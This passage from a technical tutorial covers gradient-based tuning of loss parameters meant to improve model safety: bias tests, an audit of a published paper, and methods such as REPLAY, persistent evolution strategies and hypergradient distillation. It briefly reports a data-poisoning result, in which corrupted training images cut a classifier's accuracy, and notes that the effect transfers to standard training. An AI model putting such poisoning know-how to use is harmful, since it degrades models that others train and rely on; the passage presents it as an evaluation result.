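Random search is a weak baseline when λ has thousands of components, so beating it proves little. A baseline with one or two well-chosen parameters, such as a single weight for all rare classes, is harder to beat. If the learned λ does worse, this test doesn't show why.

### Which test detects which distortion

The three middle columns are the places where another objective can slip in.

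| Test | Surrogate | Short training | Biased hypergradient | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused scores | Yes | No | No | None |
| Small-model comparison | No | No | Yes | Small models only |
| Finite difference | If it also measures the safety target | Yes | Yes | 2 full runs per direction and seed |
| Retraining | If it also measures the safety target | Often | No | About 5 full runs each for λ and schedule |
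| Shifting λ | If it also measures the safety target | Yes | Yes | 2 or more full runs per seed |
| Changing K, T or damping | No | Through T | Through K and damping | 2 or more outer runs |
| Ordinary objective | Partly | No | No | Up to 10 outer runs per objective |
| Equal compute | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | As much as the outer loop |

Retraining is also the only test here designed to show whether the result depends on a warm start. Anyone with compute for only a few full runs should retrain at the learned λ and at one shift to either side, and measure both F and the safety target. These runs cover both the retraining and shift tests, and also give a finite difference.

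### Auditing a published paper

Readers can check a lot without rerunning anything. For example, in their other main experiment, Karpukhin and Savchenko tuned a weight and a focal-loss γ for each class on image datasets where the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The outer-loop and test sets were balanced. On the ten-class dataset, accuracy was 71.33% with cross-entropy, 72.39% with a fixed γ of 1, and 74.79% with their method.

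1. **Does F match the reported score?** F is a smooth version of AUC, but the table reports accuracy. The paper acknowledges that this mismatch could limit the face-recognition results.
2. **How long are the simulated and real training runs?** The hypergradient covers one step, and the model trains for 200 epochs. Karpukhin and Savchenko list delayed effects as a limitation. Implicit differentiation, which has a different bias, reached 74.53%, so the choice of hypergradient probably mattered little here.
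3. **Which model produced the score?** It appears to be the model trained during tuning. A caption in the face-recognition experiment mentions retrained variants, but the paper doesn't discuss any results for them.
4. **How large is the difference compared with the spread between runs?** The accuracy tables give no standard deviations, so 74.79% against 74.53% can't support a ranking.
5. **Did the baselines have the same data and tuning?** The tuned methods learned from a balanced outer-loop set. The fixed losses did not, and the comparison includes only one fixed γ above zero.
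6. **Is there an ordinary outer objective for comparison?** No. All the tuned methods used the AUC surrogate, so the experiment can't show whether it works better than held-out cross-entropy.

The gain of about 3.5 points over cross-entropy is decent evidence that balanced held-out data can help set per-class loss parameters. It is much weaker evidence for the AUC surrogate, and the experiment does not show whether a few fixed class weights would have done as well.

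## Removing the bias or using another method

The right repair for a failed test depends on what caused the failure.

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The surrogate has its minimum in the wrong place | Rewrite F, or use a method that can minimize the safety target itself |
| The simulated training is too short | Lengthen it, or search over full runs |
| The hypergradient is biased | Use a better estimator |
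| λ suits only the warm-started weights | Restart the model at each outer update, or ship the model instead of the loss |

Checking the surrogate F should come before improving the hypergradient, because a more accurate hypergradient can make a faulty surrogate do more damage. In the problem with a steep and a flat direction, suppose the real safety target is ½w₁², so F should not have included w₂. Truncation hides this mistake in the K = 10 run, which stops at λ = 0.015, where the safety loss is about 0.0001. An exact hypergradient takes λ to 0.5, the true minimum of F, and the safety loss rises to 0.125.

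Some gradient faults have simple fixes, such as a larger K or the debiased first-order and penalty methods. Mehmood and colleagues show that when longer unrolling makes the estimate worse, a warm start helps in the same way as leaving out the early steps, because the weights begin near the minimum. The methods below are for cases where these fixes aren't enough.

### Exact derivatives of a whole training run

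Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves memory by recomputing training states when the backward pass needs them. With 10,000 steps and a branching factor of k = 10, it first trains the model and saves every thousandth state. It then replays the last thousand steps and saves every hundredth state, and continues this way until it replays the last ten steps and saves every state. After differentiating through those ten steps, it deletes their states and moves back to the previous ten. Data order and all other randomness must be fixed so that each replay produces the same states.

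In general, REPLAY stores about k log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. For 10,000 steps, k = 10 gives the 40 states and 5 runs from the earlier example, while k = 2 needs only about 27 states but 14 runs. With Adam, a state includes two running averages per weight, so for a billion weights, 40 states take about 480 gigabytes, compared with 120 terabytes for all 10,000. The backward pass is also slow because it has to differentiate through ordinary backpropagation, which takes two to three times as many operations, and because the implementation needs 32-bit numbers.

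An exact hypergradient is still useless if it changes completely after a small step in λ. Engstrom and colleagues therefore measure how smoothly the trained weights respond to λ. They train three models, at λ, λ + hv and λ + 2hv, where v is a random direction and h a small step. If w⁰, w¹ and w² are the resulting weights, the smoothness is

$$S=\sum_i\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\,\operatorname{sign}(w^1_i-w^0_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(w^2_i-w^1_i),\qquad d_i=|w^2_i-w^0_i| .$$

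S is 1 if every weight keeps moving in the same direction and −1 if every weight reverses direction. For example, if one weight goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 1 to 0.5, S is (2 − 0.5)/2.5 = 0.6. Computing S doesn't require a hypergradient, so errors in REPLAY can't affect it.

Standard training of a small image network on CIFAR-10 scored poorly on S. Wider layers, batch normalization before the activation functions instead of after, and a scaled-down final output all raised S. Outer optimization worked better in the smoother setups, and the smoothest setups were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. In the data-poisoning experiment, the modified routine reached 92.0% accuracy on clean data, compared with 92.8% for the standard one.

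| Task | No tuning | Best earlier method | Exact derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting image–text training data (benchmark score) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Selecting instruction data, reasoning test | 35.2% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Selecting instruction data, knowledge test | 41.2% | 41.8% | 42.5% |
| Corrupting 2.5% of training images to lower accuracy | 92.0% | 91.2% | 78.1% |

The data-selection results rely less on whole-run derivatives than the table suggests. The derivative exactly measures the effect of giving an example extra weight at a single training step, which was step 2,800 of 3,125 for the image–text data. It only approximates the effect of including the example throughout training. In the instruction-data experiment, the method tuned 270,679 example counts against a handful of target samples and showed signs of overfitting.

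The poisoning attack is better evidence, because the corrupted images can affect training from the start and each outer update trains a new model. Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the effect transfers by putting the same images into the standard routine, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. That 10.2-point drop is about three quarters of the 13.9-point drop under the modified routine. None of these experiments tuned a safety loss, which might keep more or less of its benefit. Anyone who modifies training to get usable derivatives should therefore run the retraining test with the standard routine.

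### Recent versions that differentiate less

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) divided training into 1, 10 or 20 long segments, updated the example weights after each segment, and restarted the model at the end of every full run. They found that segments of only one or a few steps did much worse, as short-horizon bias would predict.

In their main test, they trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 human preferences, with a separate set of science, math and coding preferences as the target. Test loss was 0.578, about 15% lower than with equal weights on all examples, while the best method that selects examples reached 0.619. They also replace the separate weight for each example with a rule that computes it from the example's features, which leaves fewer values to tune and can weight new data. Weights learned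 on a small model also worked for much larger ones, which matters if the final model takes too much compute to train repeatedly.

*GUILD* (2026), which guides the collection of demonstrations for imitation learning, first trains for up to about ten epochs, then differentiates through at least 50 to 100 more steps, or a full epoch if that is longer. Each computation takes 10 to 15 minutes on four GPUs.

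### Random truncation lengths

Choosing the horizon at random normally optimizes a mixture of short- and long-horizon objectives. Beatson and Adams (2019), in *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, add weights that make the average equal the hypergradient at the longest horizon. Let G₁ to G_H be the hypergradients at increasingly long horizons, with G₀ = 0 and Δ_n = G_n − G_{n−1}. The changes Δ_n add up to G_H. The method draws N with probability q(N) and computes

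$$\hat G=\sum_{n=1}^{N}W(n,N)\,\Delta_n,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \sum_{N\ge n}q(N)\,W(n,N)=1\ \text{ for every } n .$$

The single-sample version keeps only the last change and divides it by its probability, so Ĝ = Δ_N/q(N). The Russian-roulette version keeps all changes up to N and divides each by the probability of getting that far. (The randomized first-order correction described earlier is a two-term Russian roulette.)

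Take the one-weight problem where a short horizon pushed λ above its correct value of 1. At λ = 1, the single-sample version gives:

| Horizon | Probability | Change in hypergradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.227 | −0.57 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.14 |

The average is −0.0002, the 80-step hypergradient, whereas a fixed horizon of 10 always gives −0.227. An estimate takes 26 steps on average instead of 80. But the mean squared size of the estimate is

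$$\sum_n\frac{\|\Delta_n\|^2}{q(n)},$$

which is 0.22 here, so the standard deviation is 0.47. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 90 draws and 2,300 steps, so in this small problem it's better to run all 80 steps. Randomization can pay when the full horizon is much longer than a typical draw and the outer loop averages over many small updates anyway. In theory, cost and variance both stay finite even for an infinite horizon if Δ_n shrinks faster than n^(−3/2).

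The probabilities matter a lot. If an effect appears late and long horizons are rare under q, most estimates don't include it and a few are very large.

Beatson and Adams tuned a learning-rate schedule for digit classification, with horizons up to 513 steps. The single-sample estimator converged faster than fixed short horizons, and the full horizon reached a slightly better loss but took much longer. The Russian roulette estimator converged very poorly. The estimates are unbiased only for the 513-step objective, and that horizon can also be too short.

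Other estimators described as unbiased need the same scrutiny. *BROS* (2026) saves memory by working in random subspaces, and its noise in solving the linear system averages to zero. But its analysis contains an error term that disappears only once the weights reach the inner minimum.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need no derivatives because they only compare values of F after random shifts ε in λ. When run over short windows, the basic method has the usual short-horizon bias because it ignores how shifts in earlier windows affected the current weights.

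Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, fix this by adding up the shifts. They train N copies of the model, and each copy keeps its own weights from one window to the next. If F_t is the outer loss in window t and σ the size of the shifts, the estimate is

$$\hat G=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\Bigl(\varepsilon^{(i)}_1+\dots+\varepsilon^{(i)}_t\Bigr)F^{(i)}_t .$$

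The estimate includes the effect of a shift in the first window on every later window. It is unbiased for a version of F averaged over small random changes in λ, and this averaging also smooths out chaotic jumps. To score only the final model, one can use the change in F over each window as F_t, since these changes add up to the final score.

The big advantage for safety is that F need not be differentiable. The outer loop could optimize ECE itself, or the share of responses that a judge labels harmful, instead of a surrogate, though minimizing ECE alone would still reward a useless classifier. In one test, the method tuned a 5,000-step learning-rate schedule directly for validation accuracy and found the right region with short windows, while ordinary evolution strategies did not. It also tuned 29 settings at once and beat random search with less compute, but the search ranges were deliberately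 uninformative.

The drawbacks are noise and the memory needed for N copies of the model. In a small language-modeling test, variance fell slightly and then grew linearly as the number of windows increased. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) uses the same shift for a whole training run, so the variance no longer depends on the number of windows. It still grows with the number of tuned parameters, P. For a quadratic outer loss, the gradient estimate from one pair of opposite shifts has a variance of P + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. With one weight for each of SEAL's 112,000 training examples, it would take about 112,000 pairs to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

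Both methods usually update λ partway through a run, so the current weights partly reflect earlier values of λ. Smaller outer steps reduce this effect, and holding λ fixed until the run ends removes it.

### Forward mode with shared hypergradients

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the alternative of carrying derivatives forward during training. For plain gradient descent, the derivative of the weights with respect to λ follows

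$$Z_t=(I-\alpha\nabla^2_{ww}g)\,Z_{t-1}-\alpha\nabla^2_{w\lambda}g .$$

Z has one column as large as the model for every tuned parameter.

Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, use this to tune schedules. A separate value of λ for each step would need far too many columns, and its hypergradients would be very noisy. They share one value over W neighboring steps, which averages the hypergradients and bounds the mean squared error by

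$$\frac{1+c(W-1)}{W}\,E_1+\epsilon^2\,\frac{W^2-1}{12} .$$

E₁ is the error without sharing, c is the largest correlation between steps, and ε is the largest change in the average hypergradient from one step to the next. With E₁ = 0.25, c = 0 and ε = 0.001, the bound falls to 0.003 at W = 100 but rises again to 0.084 at W = 1,000.

A gradient-based method tuned seven learning rates, one momentum value and one weight decay for a CIFAR-10 network over about 10,000 training steps. It matched the best known settings in 3 hours. The best black-box competitor, BOHB, took 60 hours, and the others still hadn't matched them after 100. The search ranges were very wide, which favors gradient-based methods.

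A 12-gigabyte GPU could hold about 1,000 tuned parameters for this small network. A smoothing schedule with ten classes and ten time windows has 100, so it would fit. For a model with a billion weights, tuning the same 100 parameters would take 400 gigabytes of memory.

### Hypergradient distillation

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Online Hyperparameter Meta-Learning with Hypergradient Distillation*, compress the history of a run into one mixed-derivative product per update. They replace the Hessian with a multiple of the identity matrix, so the influence of every past step fades by the same factor γ. They evaluate the product once, at a running average of past weights and on a mixture of past batches. Every 50 training runs, they use a longer calculation to re-estimate how large the result should be.

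One test tuned a small network that weights training examples by their loss, with 40% of the labels corrupted. The method reached 60.8% accuracy on new tasks, compared with 58.5% for one-step hypergradients and 59.3% for a truncated Neumann series. It needed about 58 products per 100-step run, compared with 50 for the one-step method.

The hypergradients were closer to the exact ones than one-step estimates were, but they are still biased. A single fading factor also can't represent a mix of steep and flat directions. In the earlier problem with one of each, the mixed derivatives are constant, so distillation changes only the length of the one-step hypergradient, and descent would still stop at λ = 0.0099 instead of 0.5. Distillation is therefore a reasonable way to improve a one-step scheme that already works, but not a good way to fix one that failed because of flat directions.

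### When to drop gradients

When only a few parameters need tuning, it is usually better to train complete models at different settings and measure the safety target on each. This avoids the errors that a surrogate, a short horizon or a hypergradient can introduce, and the runs can be done in parallel. The result still needs to be checked on fresh test data.

Estimates differ on how many parameters black-box search can handle. Lee and colleagues say random and Bayesian search work well with fewer than about 100, while Micaelli and Storkey found that black-box methods scaled poorly beyond about 10. Micaelli and Storkey searched wide ranges, which probably explains much of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their own method for small problems. It matched a search over more than 1,000 learning-rate schedules in 50 updates, but those updates had to run one after another.

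Search methods that stop weak runs early reintroduce short-horizon bias. In the example with two penalties, a method that discarded whichever penalty was doing worse after 500 steps would keep A and drop B, even though B eventually does much better.

Researchers can often reduce the number of parameters first. Using one weight per data source may give most of the benefit of 100,000 example weights, and it makes a direct search possible.

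The boundaries in this table are rough. Whichever method produces it, a loss meant for reuse still needs the retraining test.

| Tuned parameters | Affordable full runs | Reuse the loss? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Dozens | Either | Random or Bayesian search over full runs |
| Up to about 10 | A few | Yes | Search on a smaller model, then compare the best settings in full runs |
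| About 10 to 1,000 | Dozens or more | Either | Forward mode with sharing if memory allows; evolution strategies if F isn't differentiable and there are at most about 100 parameters |
| Thousands or more | Hundreds | Either | Exact derivatives with smoother training |
| More than about 10 | A few | Yes | Learn a simple weighting rule on a smaller model, using long segments |
| Any number | A few | No | Warm-started tuning with truncated derivatives, then a safety test of the exact model to be shipped |
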